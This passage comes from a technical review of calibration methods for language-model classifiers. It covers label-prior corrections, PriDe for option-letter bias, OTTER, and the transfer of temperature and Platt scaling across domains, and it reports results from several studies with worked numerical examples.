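The uncorrected model labels 40 messages urgent and gets 974 of the 1,000 right. The corrected one labels 200 urgent, including 152 false alarms, and gets 846 right. The correction raises the Brier score from 0.023 to 0.079, which is worse than the 0.048 from giving every message a 5% probability of being urgent.

The correction catches 48 of the 50 urgent messages instead of 32. But if missing an urgent message is serious, the developer can get the same labels by lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.05, and the probabilities stay calibrated.

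The corrected probabilities in this example average 18%, so one division moves the predictions towards equal shares without reaching them. The shift can be larger in practice. Fei and colleagues took IMDb, a balanced set of positive and negative film reviews, and kept only between 1% and 90% of the reviews with one of the labels. On the full set, KPT was slightly more accurate than their own clustering method, at 91.6% compared with 91.0%. As the share they kept approached zero, KPT's score fell towards 50%. With 1% of one label left, always choosing the other label would be right about 99% of the time.

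LOTClass, which trains itself on its own predictions and makes no explicit assumption about label shares, also got much worse in this test, so assuming balance does not explain all of the trouble with unequal labels.

The clustering method worked better, although it also favours equal shares. It groups numerical representations of the texts into one cluster per label, and estimates each label's share as roughly midway between an equal share and the share of texts in its cluster. With two labels, a label that covers 1% of the texts gets an estimate of about 25%. When Fei and colleagues replaced the clustering algorithm with K-means, a simpler one that doesn't estimate shares, the method failed completely on the unbalanced sets. K-means also restricts the shape of the clusters, so the lack of share estimates may not be the only reason it failed.

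Milder label imbalance does less damage, and the benefit of correcting a model's strong bias toward one label can outweigh that damage. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in the MRPC dataset are paraphrases. When Zhou and colleagues tested batch calibration on it, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.4% for PaLM 2-L but rose from 66.4% to 70.1% for the smaller PaLM 2-S. Over five sets of prompt examples, PaLM 2-L's scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points without the correction and 2.6 with it, so its drop of 2.8 points is suggestive but not conclusive. The smaller model's gain is less certain, because its uncorrected scores had a standard deviation of 10 points.

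#### Estimating the shares instead

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) states its assumption that all labels are equally common as its main limitation. In its method, the model writes 100 new inputs in the style of the prompt's examples, and its average prediction on them is used to estimate how strongly it favors each label. The paper makes a good case that the model does favor some labels. On film reviews, GPT-2 XL's AUROC was typically above 0.95, but its F1 score hardly reached 0.8. The model ranked the reviews well but had its cut-off in the wrong place, which is what a wrong prior would cause.

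The method then divides by the lean without adjusting for the true label frequencies, which is correct only for balanced data. The paper describes two attempts to estimate these frequencies, one with a confusion matrix and one with expectation-maximisation, using generated texts in place of source data. The estimates were plausible in only a few runs, and were generally so unstable that accuracy fell well below the uncorrected model's. Datasets with many labels were especially difficult. DBPedia, for example, has 14 labels, so its confusion matrix has 196 entries to estimate from a small number of generated texts.

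For a developer with few labelled examples, assuming that all labels are equally frequent can be badly wrong, and so can an estimate of their true frequencies. Past records or a random labelled sample are safer than either when available.

### Inputs that are not neutral

Contextual calibration measures a model's bias toward certain labels by giving it a text such as "N/A", which is assumed to favour no label. This often works when the model labels a single text. It can fail when the model compares two texts, because the developer has to put "N/A" in both places, and two identical texts can favour a label such as "equivalent".

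In QNLI, a task of this kind, the model reads a question and a sentence and must label the pair "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that models given "N/A" for both texts tend to predict entailment, probably because the two texts match. The correction then penalises that label on every real pair, as if the model had a general bias towards it.

Suppose the model gives the "N/A" pair a 0.80 probability of entailment but is unbiased on real pairs. The correction then lowers a real pair's probability of entailment from 0.70 to 0.37, which changes the answer. Only pairs that start above 0.80 keep the entailment label.

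Domain-context calibration uses random words from the task's own texts, but this doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models find accidental connections between the random words and the examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on QNLI, on film reviews, and on CB, another task that compares two texts. Each prompt included one example per label.

| Task and model | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
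|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, PaLM 2-S | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| QNLI, PaLM 2-S | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| QNLI, PaLM 2-L | 64.7% | 69.7% | 69.0% | 87.9% |
| CB, PaLM 2-S | 45.7% | 29.6% | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| CB, PaLM 2-L | 92.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 93.2% |

On QNLI, contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 24 points but raised the larger model's by 5, probably because the larger model leaned more heavily toward one label. Batch calibration, which measures the lean on real pairs, raised the larger model's accuracy by 23 points and the smaller model's by 1. A poor estimate of a large lean can still move the probabilities in the right direction, but when a model has almost no lean, nearly all of the correction is error.

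*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* raises a more general doubt about "N/A". Models rarely see such inputs in training, so their response may be a poor guide to how they treat ordinary text. An easy check is to try several supposedly neutral inputs. If the estimated lean changes a lot from one to the next, the correction depends more on the choice of text than on the model.

### Models with little to correct

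In the table above, contextual calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on CB from 92.9% to 85.7%. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that models trained to follow instructions generally have no lean toward particular labels left to remove.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2022) report the clearest failure on an instruction-trained model in *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners*. They applied contextual calibration to T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on 38 datasets with written instructions. They gave the model no examples and used an empty string as the neutral input.

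| Tasks | No correction | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Seven classification tasks (macro-F1) | 36.8 | 33.6 |
| Seven multiple-choice tasks (accuracy) | 55.5% | 46.4% |

But Ye and colleagues found that T0 did strongly favour labels it had seen in training, such as "yes" and "no", over ones it hadn't, such as "maybe". Since T0 had a bias to correct, the correction more likely made the results worse because it measured that bias badly. It used an empty input, which is unlike anything T0 had learned to answer.

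The multiple-choice tasks have a further problem, which may explain their larger loss. Their options change with every question, so the model has no fixed set of labels to favour. Dividing by an option's probability after an empty input penalises phrases that are common in general, even when they are the right answer.

Another instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-002, did gain from a better measurement of its lean. On the tweet datasets described earlier, contextual calibration slightly lowered its score, but domain-context calibration raised it. Instruction training alone is therefore a poor reason to assume a model has no lean, or to apply a correction without first checking it on a few labelled examples.

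### Priors supplied from outside

Some methods adjust the predictions to match label frequencies supplied by the developer. They don't assume that all labels are equally common, but their results depend on how accurate the supplied frequencies are and on any settings the method needs. Much of the evidence here comes from image models. The arithmetic of a label prior is the same for images and text, but the size of the effects may differ.

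In *OTTER*, Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared two such methods on 17 image datasets and four text datasets. For images they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a written label, and for text they used BERT, a language model from 2018. One method, prior matching, learns a weight for each label so that the average prediction equals the supplied label frequencies. Their own method, OTTER, treats the frequencies as quotas and labels the whole batch at once, choosing the assignment that fills every quota with the lowest total of −ln(probability).

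For example, a model might give label 2 a probability of 0.6 on one input and 0.9 on another. Normally both inputs would get label 2. If each label has a quota of one, OTTER gives label 1 to the first input, where label 2 has the lower probability.

The table shows accuracy on some of the datasets. For the last column, Shin and colleagues estimated the frequencies with a confusion matrix built from ten labelled examples per label.

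| Dataset | No correction | Prior matching, true frequencies | OTTER, true frequencies | OTTER, estimated frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (images) | 79.8% | 9.5% | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| SUN397 (images) | 47.1% | 6.7% | 54.1% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet (images) | 60.2% | 53.6% | 62.9% | 57.7% |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 74.0% | 58.8% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CivilComments (text) | 48.4% | 57.2% | 81.4% | 55.8% |

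#### Settings tuned on the wrong data

Prior matching performed very poorly on several datasets, even when it used the true label frequencies. Shin and colleagues found it very sensitive to two settings, a temperature and the learning rate, which controls the size of each step in the search for the weights. They tuned both on a validation set with ten examples of every label. In Caltech256, by contrast, the most common label is 16 times as frequent as the rarest. They conclude that the tuning fails unless the validation set has label frequencies similar to the target's.

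The results on Amazon reviews averaged 58.8% over ten validation samples, with a standard deviation of 46 points. A spread that wide means most runs must have been almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong, depending on which examples were in the sample.

These numbers understate how well prior matching can work. Shin and colleagues ran it as a competitor to their own method, OTTER, and they say it works as well as OTTER when properly tuned. The collapse to 9.5% came from poor tuning, not from the prior, but the result is the same for a developer who lacks suitable validation data for tuning.

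Reusing weights from one set of examples on another did less harm in a simpler test. OTTER needs a whole batch at once, so Shin and colleagues also made a version that learns one weight per label from OTTER's predictions on a validation set and applies those weights to new inputs. This version was more accurate than the uncorrected model on nine of the 17 image datasets and less accurate on the other eight. Most of the losses were under 2 percentage points, but accuracy on a dataset of car models fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

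#### Wrong frequencies

OTTER improved accuracy on all 21 datasets when given the true label frequencies. With estimated frequencies, it improved accuracy on all four text datasets but did worse than no correction on 13 of the 17 image datasets. The text datasets have two or three labels, while most of the image datasets have dozens or hundreds, so there are many more frequencies to get wrong. Even with two labels, a poor estimate eliminated most of the possible gain on CivilComments.

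Shin and colleagues also ran a simulation with two labels, in which they varied the error in the label frequencies supplied to OTTER. Larger errors lowered OTTER's accuracy, but it still beat the uncorrected classifier when the true label frequencies differed a lot between the source and the target. This agrees with the rule of thumb that a rough prior helps when the mismatch is large but can hurt when it is small.

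*Improving Zero-Shot Models with Label Distribution Priors* (Kahana, Cohen and Hoshen, 2022) measured how wrong a supplied prior can be before it does harm. The paper used CLIP to guess people's ages from photographs, then trained a small add-on network to stay close to CLIP's guesses while matching an assumed distribution of ages. CLIP's own guesses were off by 7.99 years on average.

| Assumed average age | Average error in years |
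|---|---|
| 25 | 6.49 |
| 30 | 5.75 |
| 33 (from the data) | 5.73 |
| 35 | 5.91 |
| 40 | 7.14 |
| 45 | 9.25 |

An assumed average that was 7 years too high still helped a little, but one that was 12 years too high made the guesses worse than CLIP's original ones. With an assumed average of 30, raising the assumed standard deviation from 20 years to 35 also increased the error, from 5.75 to 8.26. Kahana and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust, which is reasonable when the prior is off by a few years. But the point at which a wrong prior starts to do harm depends on how wrong the original guesses were, so it doesn't carry over to other tasks.

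#### True frequencies used as quotas

Even the right frequencies can lower accuracy if a method forces the predicted labels to match them. In the example of 1,000 messages, labeling 40 as urgent gives the highest accuracy, although 50 are actually urgent. Labeling 50 would add ten messages from the group with a 0.10 probability of being urgent, and only about one of those ten would be urgent.

This matters when one label is rare and the model is weak. In the Amazon test set, 95% of the reviews have the more common label, so always choosing it would beat OTTER's 91.7%. The same is true of CivilComments, where the more common label covers 89% and OTTER got 81.4%. Shin and colleagues prove that OTTER recovers the best possible labels under label shift, but the proof assumes the quotas match the shares that the best classifier would assign. These shares can differ from the true label frequencies,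 as they do for the messages. The Bayes correction avoids this problem because it adjusts the probabilities without setting a quota.

### Why a preference for option letters travels better

A model that answers multiple-choice questions by letter may favour some letters regardless of what the options say. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models for this. On MMLU, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model normally got 53.1% of questions right. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

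Most of this preference seems to attach to the letters themselves rather than to the order of the options. Zheng and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by their correct letter and measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on each group. The standard deviation across the groups was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, only reduced it to 5.1, but removing them reduced it to 1.0. Removing the letters usually lowers accuracy, so it is not a practical fix.

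#### How PriDe measures the preference

Their correction, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's lean towards that letter times the probability it would give the option's content without any letter bias. The lean can then be separated from the content:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%. No labels are necessary.
2. Ask each sampled question once per option, rotating the contents so that each one appears under every letter once.
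3. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Raise *e* to the power of each average and rescale the results to sum to one.
4. Average these estimates over the sampled questions.
5. On all other questions, divide each letter's probability by the estimated lean and rescale.

Step 3 works because every content contributes once to every letter's average. The contents therefore add the same amount to each letter, and the rescaling removes that amount.

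Suppose a question has two options, and the model's label prior is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. Without this prior, the model would give the first option 0.70 and the second 0.30. In the original order, it gives A 0.78 and B 0.22. With the contents swapped, it gives A 0.39 and B 0.61. Step 3 returns exactly 0.60 and 0.40, and dividing the original probabilities by these and rescaling them to sum to 1 restores 0.70 and 0.30.

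With four options, sampling 5% of the questions increases the number of model calls by 15%. Rotating the options in every question and averaging the results would also remove the bias, but it takes four times as many calls as asking each question once.

PriDe avoids the objection that Fei and colleagues raised against KPT. If the correct answer in some dataset is usually C, a plain average of the model's predictions would make the model look biased towards C even if it weren't. PriDe rotates the answer options through the letters, which puts the correct one under each letter equally often, so its estimate of the bias doesn't depend on where the correct answers originally were.

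#### A prior about the model or about the data

Zheng and colleagues report that label preferences estimated in this way transfer well across domains. In their tests without examples in the prompt, the LLaMA model favoured A and B on all three benchmarks, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C and B. They call the similarity moderate because the order of preference sometimes changed between subjects.

The model's lean toward certain labels carries over to new data because it comes from the model and the prompt, which stay the same when the questions change. Label frequencies depend on the data, so a developer who moves from a source with 30% urgent messages to a target with 10% has to find the new frequency.

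Letters also have no meaning of their own, and whoever sets the test can shuffle the options so that each letter is equally likely to be correct. The frequencies are then known rather than guessed. When Shin and colleagues shuffled the options and used OTTER to make the model predict each letter equally often, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge rose from 36.0% to 45.5%. Llama 2 13B had little to gain because its preference among letters was much weaker, but with the right frequencies the correction lowered its accuracy only from 62.9% to 62.8%.

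Changing the model or the prompt can change the lean towards particular answer options. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among LLaMA models of different sizes trained on the same data. Adding examples to the prompt can reverse the lean, as it did for the 30-billion-parameter model, which avoided option C with no examples but favoured it with five. A developer who changes the model or the prompt should estimate the lean again.

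Labels with a meaning are harder to correct for, because the model's lean towards a label can also depend on the text, as GPT-J's lean towards "hate" did. A lean measured in one domain may then be wrong in the next, even with the same model and prompt, so the developer has to measure it again on text from the target domain.

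## What happens when a confidence correction is used on a new domain?

In an early study, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested the language models BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained the models on one dataset and tested them on both that dataset and a more challenging, unfamiliar one. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on the familiar data, but label smoothing was more useful on the unfamiliar data. Label smoothing trains a model on softened labels so that it never learns to be fully certain.

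Experiments from 2026 cover larger models and more varied domains. In these experiments, most corrections taken from another domain improved the probabilities, but some made them far worse.

### One model on four sets of questions

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* reports the cleanest test, because only the questions change. Qwen3-8B reasoned about each question before answering, and its confidence came from a True/False check that did not include that reasoning.

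The questions came from MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and two trivia sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. The researchers fitted a histogram map on each set and tested every map on held-out questions from all four. The table shows Brier scores, with harmful transfers in bold.

| Test questions | Accuracy | Uncorrected | Map from MMLU | Map from MMLU-Pro | Map from TriviaQA | Map from PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
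| MMLU | 83% | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.142 | 0.195 | **0.439** |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.184 | 0.255 | **0.461** |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.247 | 0.209 | **0.319** |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.382 | **0.464** | **0.437** | 0.242 | 0.148 |

Every map improved the Brier score on its own domain, and so did seven of the twelve transfers to another domain. The map fitted on MMLU-Pro, for example, worked almost as well on MMLU as MMLU's own map. The other five transfers made the score worse, and all five had PopQA as the source or the target. They also raised the average calibration error within topics, so the harm isn't specific to the Brier score.

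#### The accuracy stored in the map

The model is right less often on PopQA than on the other sets. Because most PopQA answers are wrong, a map fitted there gives low confidence, and it continues to do so on MMLU, where most answers are right.

A simple calculation shows how much damage this can do. If a map gives every answer the same confidence *q*, and the share of right answers on the target is π, the Brier score is:

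π(1 − π) + (*q* − π)²

Assigning every MMLU answer a confidence of 21%, PopQA's accuracy, would therefore score 0.139 + 0.387 = 0.53. The actual map from PopQA scored 0.439, which is better than this constant but much worse than the uncorrected score of 0.233.

The comparison with a constant is fair because the fitted maps were close to constant. On MMLU, giving every answer a confidence of 83%, the true accuracy, would score 0.139, and the map fitted on MMLU scored 0.137. On MMLU-Pro the two figures are 0.186 and 0.184. The True/False score barely separated right answers from wrong ones on these two sets, so the map could do little more than return the average. The score was more informative on the trivia sets, where the maps beat the constant by about 0.02 to 0.03.

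The uncorrected confidences were also poor, and overconfidence alone can't explain why. Full confidence in every MMLU answer would have scored 0.167, better than the 0.233 from the model's own confidences (lower is better), so the model must have doubted many right answers. A correction fitted on MMLU-Pro, where the same thing happened, raises such confidences. This is a mistake on PopQA, where 79% of answers are wrong.

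#### How large a difference in accuracy is too large?

The formula also implies, as a rough limit, that using the source's accuracy as the confidence for every prediction does harm when the squared difference between the source and target accuracies is larger than the uncorrected Brier score minus π(1 − π).

| Target | Limit on the accuracy gap | Gaps of the helpful sources | Gaps of the harmful sources |
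|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31 points | 8, 21 | 62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42 points | 8, 13 | 54 |
| TriviaQA | 24 points | 13, 21 | 41 |
| PopQA | 46 points | 41 | 54, 62 |

This limit sorts all twelve transfers correctly, even though it treats each map as a single number. It also explains why TriviaQA's map helped on PopQA while PopQA's map hurt on TriviaQA. The accuracy gap is 41 points in both directions, but the uncorrected scores on PopQA were so bad that even a map with the wrong base rate improved them. The uncorrected scores on TriviaQA were less bad, so the same mismatch made them worse.

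Twelve transfers among four datasets are little evidence for a general rule. The limit should work less well when a confidence score is informative, because the map then depends less on the average accuracy. Calculating the limit also requires labelled answers from the target, because it uses the target's accuracy and uncorrected Brier score.

### Corrections based on how the model reasoned

The same experiments tested a correction that uses more than the confidence score. Multicalibration asks for confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups of answers, which may overlap, as well as on average. The researchers fitted it as follows:

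1. Look at every combination of a group and a confidence level in the labelled data.
2. Find the combination with the largest squared gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by its share of the answers.
3. Replace the confidence of the answers in that combination with their accuracy.
4. Repeat until the remaining gaps in every group are small.

They tried two sets of groups. The first were topics, found by clustering numerical representations of the questions. The second were based on the model's written reasoning. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, read each chain of reasoning on its own and answered ten yes/no questions about it, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty, treated several answers as plausible, took back an earlier claim, or checked a step by a second method.

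In one example from MMLU, the model's reasoning helped identify calibration errors that remained after a correction based on topics. After that correction, the answers about computer security with 70–80% confidence looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But the model was right only 50% of the time when it had considered several plausible answers and 91% of the time otherwise, so overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second cancelled out in the topic's average.

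The next table averages the Brier scores over the four tests on a map's own domain and over the twelve transfers.

| Correction | Own domain | New domain | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.317 | – |
| Histogram, no groups | 0.169 | 0.304 | 5 of 12 |
| Topic groups | 0.147 | 0.290 | 3 of 12 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1 of 12 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.131 | 0.198 | 1 of 12 |

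The histogram correction lost almost all of its benefit on a new domain, while the correction based on reasoning kept most of its benefit. The reasoning-based correction did harm in only one transfer, from PopQA to MMLU, where it raised the Brier score slightly, from 0.233 to 0.240. The histogram raised it to 0.439 in the same transfer.

One possible reason, suggested by *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, is that a topic found in one set of questions may match nothing in another, but the method must still assign each new question to one of the old clusters. Questions about the model's reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, keep their meaning across domains. In six MMLU topics that the paper examines, the histogram map gave too much confidence to answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty and too little to the others, so one adjustment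 could help in all six. The adjustment carries over to other domains if the same pattern holds there.

Adding topics to the reasoning groups gave the best results on a map's own domain but slightly worse results on eleven of the twelve transfers, as usually happens when a map is fitted more closely to its source.

The reasoning groups don't remove the stored base rate. On MMLU, the correction fitted on PopQA scored 0.240, while one fitted on MMLU itself scored 0.113. Forming the groups also requires access to the model's reasoning and a second model to read it. When the small Qwen3-4B read the reasoning instead, the gains shrank on the domain where the correction was fitted, and the researchers didn't test its labels on transfers. All the results come from one answering model and four sets of factual questions, so it is unknown whether the same signs of doubt would be as informative in other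 domains, such as legal advice.

### A temperature borrowed from general instructions

A temperature is simpler to reuse on a new domain than a histogram, and its failures are easier to understand. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had been tuned to give responses people prefer. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and three collections of science and medical questions.

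For each model, they fitted one temperature on similar multiple-choice questions and another on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions with written responses.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature from Alpaca | ECE with it | Temperature from similar questions | ECE with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.53 | 0.251 | 2.18 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.85 | 0.095 | 1.42 | 0.029 |
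| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 1.48 | 0.061 | 1.98 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 2.00 | 0.274 | 6.44 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on similar questions lowered ECE for all four models, while the one fitted on Alpaca lowered it for two and raised it for the other two.

All four models were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, so they needed a temperature above 1. But the temperatures fitted on Alpaca data were below 1 for Llama and Vicuna, which made these two models even more overconfident. For example, if Llama gives two options probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the temperature fitted on similar questions lowers the 0.70 to 0.60, but the one fitted on Alpaca raises it to 0.83.

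For OLMo and Mistral, the borrowed temperature was above 1 but too low. It did almost as well as the right temperature on OLMo, but removed only about a fifth of the error on Mistral.

This pattern follows from the shape of the log loss, which has a single lowest point as T changes. Using no correction is the same as setting T to 1, so a borrowed temperature between 1 and the target's best temperature must lower the log loss on the target. A borrowed temperature on the opposite side of 1 from the best one must raise it. One that overshoots the best temperature can do either, depending on how far it overshoots. Jin and colleagues report ECE, which isn't guaranteed to follow this pattern, but their four results are consistent with it.

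A developer deciding whether to reuse a temperature fitted on one domain in another mainly needs to know whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in the new domain. The size of the miscalibration matters less, as long as the correction isn't much too strong.

Transferring a temperature from Alpaca is a hard test, because Alpaca's written responses differ from multiple-choice questions in both format and content. A temperature fitted on other multiple-choice questions would probably have harmed calibration less. But developers who want one temperature for every use of a general model face changes of about this size.

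Jin and colleagues conclude that it is better to retrain the model so that it needs no separate temperature for each domain. Their method trains on Alpaca while encouraging less concentrated predictions. It gave a lower ECE than the borrowed temperature on three of the four models, but a higher one on OLMo (0.088 compared with 0.061). It can also lower accuracy, which a temperature never does. Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The results for Llama and Mistral varied a lot between training runs, so the size of their ECE improvements is uncertain.

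### An audit of 448 transfers

Afrin and Shihab tested more pairs of domains, with much less data for each. As well as testing the corrections on the artificial shifts described earlier, they tested them on eight real kinds of task, including school maths, reading comprehension, summaries and computer code. A small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, answered 40 questions of each kind. Eight of the judges from the artificial tests, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

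Afrin and Shihab fitted each correction on 24 questions from one domain and tested it on 24 questions from another. They tested 448 transfers, using eight judges, eight source domains and seven target domains for each source. They used the other 16 questions in each target domain as a small sample for methods that need target data.

| Correction | Average Brier score | Change (95% interval) | Harmful transfers |
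|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – | – |
| Temperature, one source | 0.267 | −0.147 (−0.231 to −0.081) | 13% |
| Temperature, seven sources pooled | 0.251 | −0.163 (−0.245 to −0.090) | 17% |
| Isotonic, one source | 0.336 | −0.078 (−0.198 to −0.009) | 33% |
| Platt, one source | 0.362 | −0.052 (−0.149 to +0.005) | 34% |
| Platt with importance weights | 0.362 | −0.052 (−0.153 to +0.007) | 34% |
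| Platt, then expectation-maximisation | 0.437 | +0.023 (−0.050 to +0.088) | 49% |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | 0.243 | −0.171 (−0.254 to −0.097) | 9% |
| Platt, 16 target labels | 0.278 | −0.136 (−0.227 to −0.056) | 12% |

#### Why temperature beat Platt scaling

Platt scaling usually beats temperature scaling on the domain where it was fitted, once there are a few dozen labels. When both were applied to a new domain without refitting, temperature scaling cut the Brier score almost three times as much as Platt scaling and did harm less than half as often.

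The intercept is probably the reason, because it reflects the source domain's accuracy, which may differ from the target's. In about a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope also fell almost to zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same confidence, close to the source's accuracy. Such a map is effectively the constant from the Qwen3 calculation. Afrin and Shihab attribute the near-zero slopes to small samples and to domains where nearly all or nearly none of the answers were right.

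Temperature scaling has no intercept, so a large temperature only moves confidence scores closer to 0.5. A prediction of 0.5 always has a Brier score of 0.25, which limits how badly a strong correction can do, whichever domain the temperature was fitted on.

In the same figure, the judges' uncorrected scores averaged 0.414, much worse than giving every answer a probability of 0.5. A temperature borrowed from one source improved the average to 0.267, still slightly worse than that baseline. Even the best method, a temperature fitted on 16 target labels, only reached 0.243. The borrowed temperatures mostly removed extreme, unjustified confidence but did not turn the judges' scores into useful probabilities.

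Pooling seven source domains lowered the average Brier score a little further than using one, but it also slightly raised the share of harmful transfers. The intervals for the two methods overlap almost completely, so the audit doesn't show which is better.

#### Repairs that failed on real tasks

Importance weighting worked in the artificial tests designed for it, but it made no difference on the real tasks. The classifier used to compute the weights saw only the words and word pairs in the questions, and it separated source from target almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. A maths problem and a request for a summary share little wording, so no source question resembled the target more than the others did.

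After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, the source questions counted almost equally, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. The weighted fit was therefore nearly the same as the unweighted one. There might be more overlap under a representation based on meaning, but they didn't try one.

Expectation-maximisation was the only method that raised the average Brier score, though the interval for the change includes zero. It assumes label shift, and a judge that scores wrong code more generously than wrong sums breaks this assumption. The method also had only 16 scores in each target domain, so some of the increase may be noise.

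#### How firm the results are

With only forty questions per domain, the result for any single transfer is mostly noise, but the averages are more reliable. When Afrin and Shihab split the questions in ten different ways, the average change stayed between −0.168 and −0.125 for a borrowed temperature and between −0.060 and −0.019 for Platt scaling. A temperature fitted on target labels was the best method, or tied for best, in all ten splits.

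They also repeated all 448 transfers with answers from a different model, Llama 3.2 1B, and the main methods ranked in the same order. Borrowed temperatures did harm in 8% of transfers, Platt maps in 24%, and expectation-maximisation in 59%. Temperatures fitted on 16 target labels did harm in 5%.

Some labels are probably wrong, because in two domains, summaries and TruthfulQA, automatic rules compared each answer with a reference text and a small model settled the borderline cases. Some judges also often failed to state a usable number. Gemma 2 2B failed on 21% of items, and Afrin and Shihab scored each of these 0.5. Leaving the failures out hardly changed the results.

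The judges in these 448 transfers were also small. Stronger judges, whose uncorrected scores are better, gained less from borrowed corrections.

#### Better probabilities, worse decisions

A correction can improve the probabilities and still worsen the performance of a system that uses them. Afrin and Shihab simulated a system that accepts an answer when the judge's score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining. They then applied a Platt map fitted on all the other domains together.

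The map pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%. The average loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Abstaining on every answer would have given a loss of 0.5, so the system was no better than that even before the correction.

A lower cut-off on the corrected scores could have accepted the same answers as before. The problem comes from combining a correction fitted on another domain with a fixed cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense only if an answer with a corrected score of 0.5 has an even chance of being right in the new domain, and an intercept fitted elsewhere doesn't guarantee that.

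### Does the accuracy gap predict harm?

For Qwen3-8B, the difference in accuracy between source and target seems to explain most of the change in Brier score. The two have a correlation of about 0.8 across the twelve transfers of the histogram map. In the audit, the corresponding correlation for Platt scaling was only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 with the second set of answers.

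The audit's correlation would have looked better, at 0.44, if Afrin and Shihab had calculated the gap from all the labels, including those used to score the corrections. That method would have been careless, because chance errors in the labels would have affected both the gap and the outcome.

Part of the disagreement comes from sample size. Each Qwen3 accuracy is based on about 3,000 to 4,000 answers, so it is precise to about a percentage point. The audit estimated each gap from 16 labels per domain. If a judge's answers are right half the time in both domains, the standard error of the gap is about 18 points. Noise that large weakens any correlation, even if the true gaps matter a lot.

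The four Qwen3 datasets also exaggerate how well gaps predict harm, because one of them, PopQA, is so unusual. The six transfers that don't involve PopQA have gaps of 8 to 21 points, and the correction helped in all six. No transfer has a gap between 21 and 41 points, where data would be most useful. All the larger gaps involve PopQA, so some other peculiarity of its questions could have contributed to the harm.

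By the rough limit above, the worse the uncorrected scores are, the larger the gap must be before a correction does harm. The average uncorrected Brier score in the audit was 0.414, and π(1 − π) can't exceed 0.25. In a domain with that average score, even a map that always returned the source's accuracy would do no harm until the gap passed about 40 points. But the judges' Brier scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.875 across domains, and where they were already good, a much smaller gap would be enough to cause harm.

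The audit's statistics support this reading. Afrin and Shihab tested several measures as predictors of the corrected Brier score on the target. Once they accounted for the other measures, the accuracy gap was not a reliable predictor for either Platt scaling or temperature scaling. The uncorrected Brier score, estimated from the 16 target labels, was a reliable predictor with both the first and second sets of answers.

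The two sets of results are compatible. A very large gap is a good reason to distrust a map fitted on another domain if the map includes a base rate, as the lower bound on calibration error also implies. A small or moderate gap is weak evidence either way, because the outcome also depends on the uncorrected scores and on how the relation between score and accuracy changes.

The kind of correction also matters. In the audit, the estimated effect of the gap was more than four times as large for Platt scaling as for temperature scaling. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, but a larger effect for Platt scaling is what one would expect if the stored base rate causes most of the harm.

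### Domains with errors in the same direction

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found no harm from using a correction on a new domain, for any pair of domains tested. Its method is meant to make answers sound as confident as they should be, using phrases such as "probably" or "I believe". It corrects a confidence score with a Platt map, looks up hedging phrases that match the corrected score, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. Three other models then rate how confident the rewritten answer sounds.

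One study tested five models on MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (a reading comprehension dataset) and TruthfulQA. For each dataset, it fitted a confidence correction on 30% of the data and applied that correction to all three datasets. It tried three confidence scores, one each based on the wording of the answer, its token probabilities, and the agreement among 20 sampled answers.

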